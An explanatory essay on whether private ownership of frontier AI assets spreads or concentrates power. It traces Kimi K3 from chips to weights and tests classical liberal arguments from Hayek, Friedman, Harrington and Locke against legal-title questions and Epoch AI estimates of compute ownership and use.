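# Does owning AI model weights and compute spread power or concentrate it?

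## What is owned in frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies develop them, and these companies own them as private property, much as a manufacturer owns its designs and machines. Classical liberals have long defended private property as a protection for freedom because it divides control of productive resources among many independent owners, so that no single person or government controls them all. Frontier AI is privately owned, but it has few owners. This raises the question of whether private ownership of frontier AI spreads power, as liberals argued private property does, or concentrates it.

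An AI company's assets include chips, data, model weights (a very large file of numbers) and a service that it sells. Whether owning them spreads or concentrates power depends heavily on which of them more than one person can use at once. Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich or an hour of a surgeon's time. Any number of people can use a non-rival good, such as a recipe, without getting in each other's way. A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others out. For example, a cinema with empty seats can admit one more person without leaving less for the rest of the audience, but it can also turn away anyone without a ticket.

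### From chips to a weights file

Kimi K3 is a convenient model to follow through each stage of its making. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled it in July 2026 and published the finished model ten days later, so outsiders know how big it is and what it takes to run, which they do not know about the leading American models. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reported that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in its tests.

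Frontier AI development starts with compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Moonshot seems to get a good part of its compute from another company. Rooprai, writing for Reuters on 31 July 2026, relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which is also one of Moonshot's largest investors. Alibaba denied supplying one type of chip, the H200, and Reuters could not confirm the story. Compute is rival, because a chip running Moonshot's training at full speed cannot also serve another company, and serving both at full speed requires a second chip. Under an agreement like the reported one, the customer has a claim on chip time that ends when the agreement does.

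The next ingredient is data. Moonshot has not published K3's training data, but the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company trained the previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't prevent another's. *Data for Inclusion* (2025) contrasts it in this respect with labour and capital. The same encyclopedia article can be used to train K3 and Claude, and in a student's project.

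Companies can still restrict access to data by keeping it on their own servers or selling it under contracts that forbid the buyer to pass it on. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which proposes a way to record data in company accounts, contrasts health records, which privacy law and commercial sensitivity keep in few hands, with public weather data, which almost anyone can use. The paper calls the restricted data "rivalrous", but "excludable" is the more usual word, since one person's reading of a health record doesn't stop another from reading it. Developers also make data themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six models unrelated to Moonshot's similarly named project, describes about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, which is text that a model generates for use in training. Producing such text takes chip time, so a developer short of chips will also find it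 harder to obtain.

It matters who holds the legal right to data as well as who has a copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a mathematical model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which data is a by-product of what people buy and firms use it to improve their products. If firms own the data, they sell little of it for fear of helping a competitor, so society gets less use out of it than it could. If consumers own it, they can sell the same data to many firms, and the result is close to the best possible, provided that selling is cheap and easy. If the government bans sales to protect privacy, people can end up worse off than under either kind of ownership. These results are theoretical, and the model's data is a record of purchases, whereas much of the text used to train a language model comes from authors who were never the developer's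 customers. Still, the model shows that although many firms can use the same data at once, how many do so can depend on who legally owns it.

Training uses the chip time and the data to produce the model's weights, the internal numbers that hold most of what it has learned. An algorithm runs through the text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores them in a compact format of about four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to some 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note Simon Willison (2026) posted on his blog on the day of release, and fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

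Anyone who has a model's weights can also use them to build the next model. Developers usually train in two phases, a long pre-training on general text and a shorter post-training that improves particular skills, and starting from existing weights lets them skip the long phase. Moonshot did this with its own model K3, giving it more post-training to make K3.1 Pro. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion.

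The last stage is inference, running the finished model to answer requests, which again requires chips. K3 has 896 specialised blocks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are used at any moment, according to Moonshot AI's published description of the model. The others still have to stay in memory because the next token may need them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one Nvidia server with eight B300 chips and needs at least sixteen chips of the previous generation. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for a B300, so renting the minimum of eight costs roughly $18 to $24 an hour for as long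 as the model is kept running.

Customers of AI companies usually buy answers as a service. Like the chips it runs on, this service is rival, meaning that one customer's use leaves less for others, even though the model weights file is not.

### A file and a chip

A university with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download the weights of Moonshot's K3 in about three and a half hours, and Moonshot's own copy would be unaffected. A thousand universities could do the same, and none would slow down any other once the downloads were over. The cost of copying the weights is almost unrelated to the cost of training the model, which took a long run on thousands of chips.

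A chip, by contrast, handles many requests at once and divides its capacity among them. SemiAnalysis measured the trade-off between speed per user and total throughput for K3 on the B300. When each user received 30 tokens a second, one chip processed 7,855 tokens a second in total. At 100 per user the total fell to 4,051, and at 200 to 2,027. Past a certain point, an operator who wants both more users and faster answers has to add chips.

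Moonshot ran short of computing power within days of unveiling K3. On Sunday 19 July it stopped taking new subscribers, saying that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity", as quoted in AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that the company reserved all its computing power for existing subscribers. It promised to admit others as new capacity arrived. An analyst at the research firm Omdia thought the company had probably just underestimated how popular K3 would be. Moonshot had the weights and could copy them as often as it liked, but it didn't have enough chips to serve more subscribers.

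Eight days later the weights were public, and Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to the companies hosting a model. Most charged the same as Moonshot, and each ran its copy on chips that Moonshot did not have to buy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, had predicted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in other companies' hands. Much of the disagreement about who holds power in AI goes back to this difference between weights, which anyone can copy once they are published, and chips, which somebody has to build more of as use grows.

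### Open-weight and closed release

Because the file is easy to copy, the developer has to choose whether to let people copy it. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Customers never get the weights and instead use the model through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify on their own hardware.

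Politicians and journalists often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that other people can replicate the work or study how it was made. He places releases on a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models short of full openness because they come with much but not all of their training data. K3 also falls short. Moonshot published the weights and code but only a description of how it collected the data, so nobody outside could rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. There are exceptions. *K2-Horizon*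 set out to make the whole process public, from the first training run to deployment, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its weights, data and code.

The owner of an open-weight model can still set terms for its use. The Moonshot AI licence for K3 lets anyone copy, run, change and sell the software free of charge, subject to some conditions. A company that sells access to hosted models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product that runs on K3 must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally. Other developers set fewer conditions. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, uses the MIT licence, which lets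 people do nearly anything with the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. Lambert adds that courts have not yet tested many of the stricter terms. Moonshot therefore relies on contract and the courts, rather than the secrecy that closed developers mainly use to keep others out, and it has no practical way to recall copies that people have already made.

### The holders, and the difference between power and wealth

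Several kinds of organisation own these assets, and some fit more than one category. Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design and sell the hardware. Hyperscalers have the largest data centres. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI counts Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the US hyperscalers. All of these except Meta rent out part of their compute. Frontier labs develop the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic own their weights but get almost all their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab, and it designs many of its own chips. Open-weight developers, which publish model weights, include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed.

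States hold some of these assets directly. The Swiss consortium, for example, trained its model on public supercomputers. More often, states influence what others can hold. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which it could do without owning any of the chips. According to Chan, Chinese labs talk about the resulting shortage "all the time".

That is a case of power without ownership, and it is why power and wealth need separate words. Wealth is a claim on goods, either money or things that a person can exchange for money. Power is the ability to decide what other people may do or have. An heiress with a large block of non-voting shares in a cloud company may be very rich, but her shares give her no say over which customers get chips or on what terms. An administrator at the same company may own no shares, yet he can suspend a customer's account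 and shut off the customer's model. His power depends partly on his employer, since a manager can overrule or fire him, and the heiress could sell her shares and buy influence elsewhere. Even so, a list of shareholders would put her near the top and leave him out, although he can cut off a customer's access.

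## The classical liberal argument, premise by premise

In the 1940s many people in Britain wanted the state to own industry and run it to a single plan. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek warned them that they would lose their political freedom as well as their economic freedom. The core of his argument is in a page or two of the chapter "Who, Whom?", named after a phrase he attributed to Lenin about who plans for whom.

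Hayek thought nationalisation would create a power that nobody had held before, whereas socialists expected it to move existing power from capitalists to the public. So long as many people own the factories, no single owner can decide what a particular worker earns or how he lives, because the worker can leave for an employer who offers better terms. An authority that owned every factory could decide both. Hayek concluded that private property protects even people who have none, because control of the means of production is "divided among many people acting independently" and so "nobody has complete power over us". He wrote that a member of a small religious minority who owns nothing is freer when others in his community own businesses and can hire him than he would be with a nominal share in property that belonged to everyone.

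The American economist Milton Friedman, in his essay "Capitalism and Freedom" (1981, a reprint of a text from the early 1960s), put more weight on how private owners can limit the power of governments. He saw the concentration of power as the main danger to freedom, and the market as part of a system of checks and balances in which economic power is "a check to political power instead of an addition to it". A socialist in the United States, he argued, could campaign against capitalism and still earn a living, since private employers could hire him. In a socialist country, where every income comes from the state, an advocate of capitalism would depend on the state for his wages.

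Friedman thought capitalism was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient. He called it necessary because he could not think of a society with a large measure of political freedom that lacked a mainly private economy. But Fascist Italy, Fascist Spain and Czarist Russia all had economies built mainly on private enterprise, and none was politically free.

He also tried to explain why economic power is easier to spread than political power. A country can hardly have two presidents, but it can gain a millionaire without losing another, so there is room for many "independent foci of power". He offered this as speculation outside his own field. It is the weaker part of the case, because an extra millionaire adds a new centre of power only if her money lets her decide something.

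### The six premises

Neither economist set the argument out as a proof. Put in order, it needs six premises:

1. Title gives control. Whoever legally owns an asset decides how others may use it.
2. The holders are many.
3. The holders act independently of one another.
4. Competition and dispersed knowledge keep the holders many.
5. The holders are independent of the state.
6. People who own none of the assets can turn from one owner to another.

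The conclusion is that nobody has complete power over anyone else.

Hayek assumed that owning property means controlling it. He wrote of property "divided among many owners" and, a few lines later, of control divided among many people, as if the two were the same. A farmer who ploughs his own field both owns and controls it, but a shareholder can own part of a company without having any control over it, like the heiress whose shares carry no votes.

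Hayek's reasoning counts against private property if there is only one owner. He wrote that whoever controlled all the means of production would have complete power, whether that was a dictator or "society" as a whole. By the same reasoning, a private company that owned every factory would have as much power over workers as a government that did.

Having many holders doesn't help if they decide together. If ten employers agree on a list of people not to hire, the people on that list are no better off than if there were only one employer.

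Only the premise about competition and knowledge concerns whether ownership stays dispersed over time. Hayek held that no central body could gather and keep up with all the facts that separate producers know about their own circumstances, and that prices coordinate those producers better than any plan. For this to work, he added, each producer must have to adapt to prices and be unable to control them. Without this premise, the argument applies only to a single moment. Bankruptcies and mergers could reduce ten owners to two within a decade, ending the protection the ten gave, even if property law stayed the same.

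Owners' independence from the state matters for two reasons. Friedman's check on government works only if owners can safely displease it. Non-owners also need owners to be independent, because a government that can pressure every owner through licences, contracts or threats can have the same person refused by all of them. Many owners may then compete hard on price but act together on any matter the government cares about.

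The last premise, exit, extends the benefit from owners to everyone else. Friedman derived it by imagining a group of Robinson Crusoes, each household on its own island and able to feed itself. These households trade only when both sides gain, because each can always produce for itself instead. He argued that money and firms leave the essential point unchanged. But few employees today could feed themselves from their own land, so their protection, as Friedman says, is the existence of other employers, and a customer's is the existence of other sellers. That protection fails if the others have no room, charge too much or are too hard to switch to. When Moonshot ran short of chips and stopped taking new subscribers, people could still go to another AI company, but only because the others had not run short as well. Legal theorists such as Robert Hale and Morris Cohen, who described property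 itself as a form of coercion, directed their strongest criticism at this premise.

Even if all six premises hold, the argument rules out only complete power. An owner may still have a great deal of power over someone who can leave only with difficulty, and Hayek admitted that the price of following one's inclinations "may be high, and to many appear too high".

### Three towns

A thought experiment separates the premises from private ownership itself. Suppose a remote town has 1,000 houses, all rented, and a schoolteacher living in one of them writes letters to the newspaper complaining about the drains.

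In the first version, one landlord owns all 1,000 houses. He bought them fairly, and the courts enforce his leases like any others. If he dislikes the teacher's letters, he can decline to renew her lease, and she will have to leave town. He may never need to do this, because she may stop writing once she knows that he could.

In the second version, ten landlords own 100 houses each and compete for tenants. The teacher's landlord can still evict her, but any of the other nine with an empty house would rather collect her rent than leave it empty, so she can keep writing about the drains.

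The third version also has ten landlords with 100 houses each, but all of them have borrowed from the same banker, who can call in the loans at short notice. The banker sits on the council that looks after the drains. He lets the landlords know that he thinks the teacher is a bad risk, and all ten refuse to rent to her.

All three towns have private property, but only the second fits Hayek's argument, and ownership records would not show this. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 in the first town (100 squared) and 1,000 in both of the others (ten times 10 squared).

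Suppose any one decision-maker has an even chance of refusing the teacher. Her chance of finding no house is one in two in the first town. It is one in 1,024 in the second, if the ten landlords decide separately, and one in two again in the third, where the banker decides for all of them. With three landlords who decided separately, it would be one in eight, so she is safer with three independent landlords than with ten who depend on the banker. The even chance is invented, but any other probability between zero and one gives the same ranking.

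A defender of the argument can reply that the landlords could borrow elsewhere. If they can, the third town becomes like the second. Landlords need to be able to leave their lender just as tenants need to be able to leave their landlord. How much OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the indebted landlords depends on how easily they could switch compute suppliers.

*Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) describes a case in which owners failed to act together. The Hollywood studios had agreed not to employ writers they suspected of communism, but these writers went on selling scripts under false names because a producer who bought a good script made money from it. Competition gradually weakened the blacklist, which is good evidence that rivals tend to break agreements when doing so is profitable and easy to hide. The banker's landlords are less able to do this, since he can see who lives in their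 houses and can ruin them.

### Power follows property

Hayek expected competition to take care of the number of owners, but an older line of writers thought that number was the whole question. James Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, published in 1656 after the English Civil War, set out a constitution for an imaginary country modelled on England. Harrington held that the form of government follows what he called the balance of property in land. If one man has about three quarters of the land, the country will be an absolute monarchy, as under the Ottoman sultan. If nobles and clergy have that share, it will be a mixed monarchy. If the people hold the land so widely that no small group outweighs them, it will be a commonwealth.

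Harrington's explanation was that people who need bread serve whoever feeds them, so someone who feeds a whole people rules it. The same is true of armies, because an army "is a beast that has a great belly". Whoever has the land to feed soldiers will end up commanding them, even if the law puts someone else in charge. He thought the worst case was for the nobles and the people to each hold half the land, because neither side could settle the matter until it had devoured the other.

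Harrington's remedy was a permanent law, which he called an equal agrarian, that keeps land distributed so that no small group can overpower the rest through what it owns. He was less worried about money and goods because wealth of that kind, he wrote, has no roots and is "as it were upon the wing". He made an exception for trading states such as Holland and Genoa, where treasure could count as much as land. By that test, a data centre looks more like land because it needs a site and a power supply, while a weights file is much closer to money and goods.

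On 26 May 1776, John Adams wrote to James Sullivan that Harrington had shown that "Power always follows Property". Adams thought this as certain in politics as the equality of action and reaction is in mechanics. He concluded that the only way to keep power on the side of liberty was to make land easy to acquire and to divide it into small quantities, so that most people owned some.

Adams was writing about who should vote, and his second conclusion was that the rules should not change. Sullivan wanted to let men without property vote on some laws. Adams wrote that such men depend on whoever feeds, clothes and employs them, and that they vote as some man of property directs.

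Hayek disagreed, and thought that private property protected people without any "scarcely less" than it protected owners. Adams thought a labourer who owned nothing had a master, but Hayek pointed out that he could change masters. Which description is right depends on how many other employers there are and how hard it is to move. Those facts vary by place, and neither man could settle them by reasoning. Harrington and Adams would still have told the teacher in the first town that private ownership was doing her no good. They thought it spreads power only where many people are owners, and that a country must act to keep ownership widespread.

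### Competition as a limit on private power

In the 1930s a group of German scholars at the University of Freiburg reached a similar view about industry. The economist Walter Eucken and the lawyer Franz Böhm were the best known, and their school is called ordoliberalism, from the Latin word for order. They wanted free markets but did not believe that markets would stay competitive if the state left them alone.

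Recent German history had persuaded them. An article on the school in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, describes how German firms formed cartels, which are agreements among competitors to control a market together. In 1897 the Imperial Court ruled that these agreements were binding, so a firm could not leave a cartel against the other members' wishes. Germany had about 700 cartels in 1914 and about 2,500 in 1930. The firms still had separate owners, but they lost their independence because the court enforced their private contracts. When the National Socialists came to power, they passed a law on compulsory cartels and took full control of the existing system.

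In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, first published in German in 1949, Eucken (2006) expected this to recur because he thought sellers and buyers always try to escape competition when they can. Three bakers in a medieval town had no reason to compete when they could agree on a price, and modern firms are no different. Laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone, therefore made employees dependent on employers and consumers on monopolists, even though the law guaranteed everyone's freedom. The groups that had gained power then used it to win tariffs and other favours from the state, which made them stronger and able to win more.

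Eucken opposed nationalising the monopolies because that puts economic and political power in the same hands. He also distrusted giving workers a share in running them. Under a German law of 1919, representatives of the miners joined the management of the coal cartel, and they often agreed to higher coal prices in return for higher wages, so giving more people a say did not help the customers.

His own solution was an independent monopoly office, answerable only to the law, which he considered as indispensable as the Supreme Court. It would break up avoidable monopolies and make unavoidable ones, such as a city's gas supplier, behave as if they had competitors. He suggested that patent owners might have to license their patents to any serious applicant for a reasonable fee. Böhm called competition "the most ingenious disempowerment instrument in history". On this view, the main merit of competition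 is political, because a firm that can lose its customers cannot order them around.

Eucken counted a market as fully competitive only if buyers and sellers took prices as given, as a wheat farmer does. In his terms, two oil groups selling below cost to damage each other were fighting a battle for monopoly. A price war among a handful of frontier labs would probably count as one too.

### Private monopoly or the state

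The standard liberal answer is that the state is the greater danger even when private ownership is concentrated. Hayek thought that a multimillionaire who was his neighbour, and perhaps his employer, had much less power over him than the lowest official who could use the state's force to decide whether he may work. Friedman noted that even in Czarist Russia some people could change jobs without asking the authorities, because private property limited the state's power a little.

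Hayek argued that even if the railways, road transport, air transport, gas and electricity all had to be monopolies, consumers would still be much better off with five separate owners than with one central authority over all five. A private monopoly is rarely complete and rarely lasts, because other firms may enter the market. A state monopoly can use the law to keep them out, and people who criticise it are criticising the government.

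He still opposed monopoly. Where one was unavoidable, he preferred to leave it in private hands under strict state control, with price controls tight enough to prevent extraordinary profits. He accepted that the service might get worse, since he would rather put up with some inefficiency than have "organised monopoly control my ways of life". A study of his views on competition by the IEA (2023), a British free-market think tank, likewise concludes that he did not support laissez-faire and saw a positive role for government in setting the market's legal rules.

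Hayek later argued that a monopolist's power can become coercion. His example in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, is the owner of the only spring in an oasis. People settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, the other sources dried up, and now they must do whatever he demands. Hayek thought such cases were rare, because the monopolist must control something crucial to people's existence or to what they most value. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, argues that Hayek was wrong to call this coercion, because the owner is only refusing to make an exchange. *Hayek's Constitution of Liberty*, a sympathetic retrospective in an economics journal, faults him for not explaining why the right to refuse a customer is vital in competitive markets but open to regulation under monopoly. The first two towns illustrate the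 difference, since the single landlord and the ten rivals all have the right to turn the teacher away, but only the single landlord can make her homeless by using it.

In still later work, Hayek relied more on very large companies to restrain each other. According to Econlib, he argued that nobody can know the best size for a firm in advance, and that a dominant electrical company may have no challenger until a large car or chemical company enters its industry. This fits AI fairly well, since Google and Meta were already giants in other businesses when they began to compete with OpenAI. But Hayek's argument also implies that only people who already run very large companies can act as a check.

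Friedman was more lenient toward private monopoly. In the 1962 book he granted that exchange is fully voluntary only when people have close alternatives, and that monopoly takes these away. Where technology leaves room for only one firm, he saw three bad options: private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation. His teacher Henry Simons had come to prefer public ownership after watching American regulators, while Eucken had come to prefer regulation after watching the German state railways. Friedman said he had learned from both. He reluctantly chose private monopoly if its effects were tolerable, because he expected technical change to undermine it sooner than it would public monopoly or regulation.

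The liberal economist Ludwig von Mises, in a chapter that opens with *The Nature of Monopoly and its Significance for the Formation of Prices*, denied that a monopolist can dictate prices at will. In 1949 he and Eucken clashed over monopoly and the role of the state at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, an international association of liberal scholars that Hayek had founded. Vanberg's *The Freiburg School* traces the quarrel to their different ideas of a market. Mises wanted a market that the government did not hamper, while Eucken thought that every market depends on chosen rules about contracts, companies and patents, so the state cannot avoid choosing and should choose rules that favour competition.

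The ordoliberals did not deny that the state was the most dangerous power. Several members of the Freiburg circles were in prison in the last months of the war and barely escaped execution. They disagreed with Mises about whether private concentration protects anyone from the state, and the German cartels are strong evidence that it may not. Hayek's comparison gives a good reason to prefer several private monopolists to one state monopolist, but no reason to think that a private monopoly spreads power. It also assumes that the monopolists are separate from each other and from the government, which would be doubtful if a single AI company supplied the railways, the gas company and the ministry that regulates them.

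### Locke's limits and the hoarding of compute

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke built limits into the right of property. A person comes to own something in nature by mixing labour with it, as when he picks an apple. But he must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the proviso, and he may take only what he can use before it spoils. Locke loosened the second limit by observing that gold does not spoil, so people can pile up money without wasting anything.

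Kevin Frazier's *Locke, Meet Claude* (April 2026) applies these ideas to AI. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, defends property against the state. He was responding to the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. A federal judge had suspended the label. Frazier draws four lessons from Locke. People who tailor AI tools to their own lives mix their labour with them and gain something like a property claim. The liberty to follow a profession includes using and selling AI. Government has a role in keeping access to AI's ingredients broad. And because governments exist to protect property, the burden of justifying a restriction falls on them.

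Tailoring an AI assistant may give someone a claim to own it without giving her control over it. Someone who has spent a year teaching an assistant her habits has put labour into it, but if the model is closed, she has no copy of the weights, and the company can withdraw the assistant along with everything she taught it. Frazier's reasoning would support her claim against the company as readily as a claim by her or the company against the government, but he develops only the claim against the government.

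Frazier's third lesson bears most directly on who holds the assets. He complains that large studios use copyright to keep good training data from developers, which makes it harder for start-ups to compete and leaves power with a few firms. Locke's objection to waste seems to apply, because many developers can use the same data without using it up, though a studio may lose income when others train on its films. Frazier also suggests that single firms controlling ever more scarce computing resources may become "a Lockean concern", and that somebody needs to work out what spoilage would mean for compute.

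Locke's rule against spoilage probably applies to chips more simply than Frazier implies. An hour of chip time that nobody uses is lost for good, like an apple that rots, so keeping chips idle to deny them to rivals would break the rule more plainly than hoarding gold would. But Frazier expects the big owners to use their chips. He worries about whether researchers and scientists will have enough left for basic work. That concern falls under Locke's proviso that enough and as good be left for others, which applies to chips because one person's use leaves less for everyone else.

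Locke's proviso is easier to satisfy for weights. A developer who trains a model and keeps the file secret takes nothing from the commons, since the file did not exist before. Anyone else remains free to train another, though in practice only people who can get the chips and data can do so. The owner of a closed model therefore has a fairly strong claim to the file under Locke's test while compute is plentiful, and a weaker one as a few firms buy up the supply.

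## Who owns, who rents and who controls

The first of the six premises is that legal title gives control. In frontier AI, companies have clear title to their chips, patchy title to their model weights and contested title to much of their training data. The company that holds title to an asset is also often not the one that uses it.

### Legal title to chips, weights and data

A chip is ordinary property, like a lorry. Its owner can use it, rent it out, sell it, borrow against it, and recover it if it is stolen. Export controls limit where the owner may send it but rarely make it unclear who owns it.

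No single law gives a developer title to a weights file. Closed developers rely mainly on trade secret law, which in the United States protects valuable information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. OpenAI could sue an employee who took a copy of its weights, but it could not use trade secret law against a competitor who trained an equally good model independently. If the file became public, it would lose this protection. Contracts add some protection, but they bind only the people who agreed to them.

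Copyright would give a developer a much stronger claim to its weights than a licence alone, because it binds everyone, but whether it covers weights is uncertain. US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court applied that rule in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a dispute over an image that an AI system had made by itself. People wrote the training code for Moonshot's K3 and chose its data, but an algorithm set each of the 2.8 trillion weights. If copyright does not cover them, Moonshot's licence binds only those who accepted it, and someone who got the file from a friend could perhaps ignore its conditions.

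Developers' rights in their training data are weaker still, because other people wrote much of it. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training of models on books it had bought was fair use, so the company needed no permission, but that it had no right to keep a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

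Two European courts then disagreed about whether weights contain copies of the training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model's weights did not store Getty's pictures and so were not an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that the weights of OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, since the models could reproduce them. On the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter has some say over what a lab may do with its own weights.

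### Owning without deciding

Clear legal ownership doesn't settle who makes the decisions. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, shareholders were so scattered that managers were in control. The shareholders had a claim on the profits and little else. This complicates Hayek's argument, because ownership can spread to many people while only a few make the decisions.

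Some technology companies have since kept their founders in control. Mark Zuckerberg owned about an eighth of Meta in 2025 but had about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together owned a similarly small part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but had just over half the votes. Millions of people own some of Meta and Alphabet through their pension funds, but the founders could outvote them even if they all voted the same way.

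In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined owning an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide whatever contracts and the law leave open. Somebody must have this right because no contract can cover every case. Suppose a cloud contract fixes the price, the number of chips and the length of the lease, but doesn't specify which customer loses capacity when a substation fails. The owner of the chips decides, and both sides know this when they next negotiate.

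Several companies can share the ownership and use of one data centre. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI uses the computers but, as far as Epoch knows, owns none of the equipment or the site.

### Counting the owners

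The second premise is that there are many holders. The best public evidence on compute comes from Epoch AI, which counts chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. It estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

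Epoch has no access to the companies' inventories, so it estimates their chip holdings from sales. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For 2025, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to about 13% because Meta's investment had grown too fast to fit the lower figure. Epoch counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies, and all Huawei chips as Chinese.

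Epoch has already revised this careful estimate. An earlier version put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60%. The revision changed the share by several points but left the rise over two years at roughly seven or eight points. Epoch leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, which are few so far, and its unit compares chips by arithmetic speed, ignoring memory and software. It assigns ownership informally, to whichever company seems to control the chips, so it counts a data centre that xAI owns jointly with outside investors as xAI's.

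The Chinese figure is the least certain because it omits smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch separately estimates that the smuggled chips amounted to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Including them would put the Chinese share between about 7% and 13%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by location instead of by owner and report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

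All these shares go out of date quickly. Bogaart and her colleagues add that the new capacity delivered each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues through December, the chips delivered in 2026 will have more computing power than all earlier chips combined, and the figures for the end of 2025 will cover less than half of the total.

### Owners and users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, which cover how much compute the leading labs use, regardless of who owns it. The table compares these estimates, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the ownership figures. The ownership figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article on Epoch's data. Shares assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. All amounts are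 in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Company | Compute owned | Share of world total | Compute used by its frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | no estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | has no frontier lab |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | has no frontier lab |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% | 0.6 |
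| OpenAI | almost none | about 0% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | almost none | about 0% | 1.2 |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other lab while owning almost none. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind could have been ahead, since Epoch's range for it is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how many of the 20 million sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Josh You, concludes that the labs probably used less than half. It assumes that chips take about three months to install, which gives 16 million in operation and a share of 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Much of the rest goes to recommending videos and advertisements at Google and Meta or to other cloud customers. The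 labs' share may well rise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

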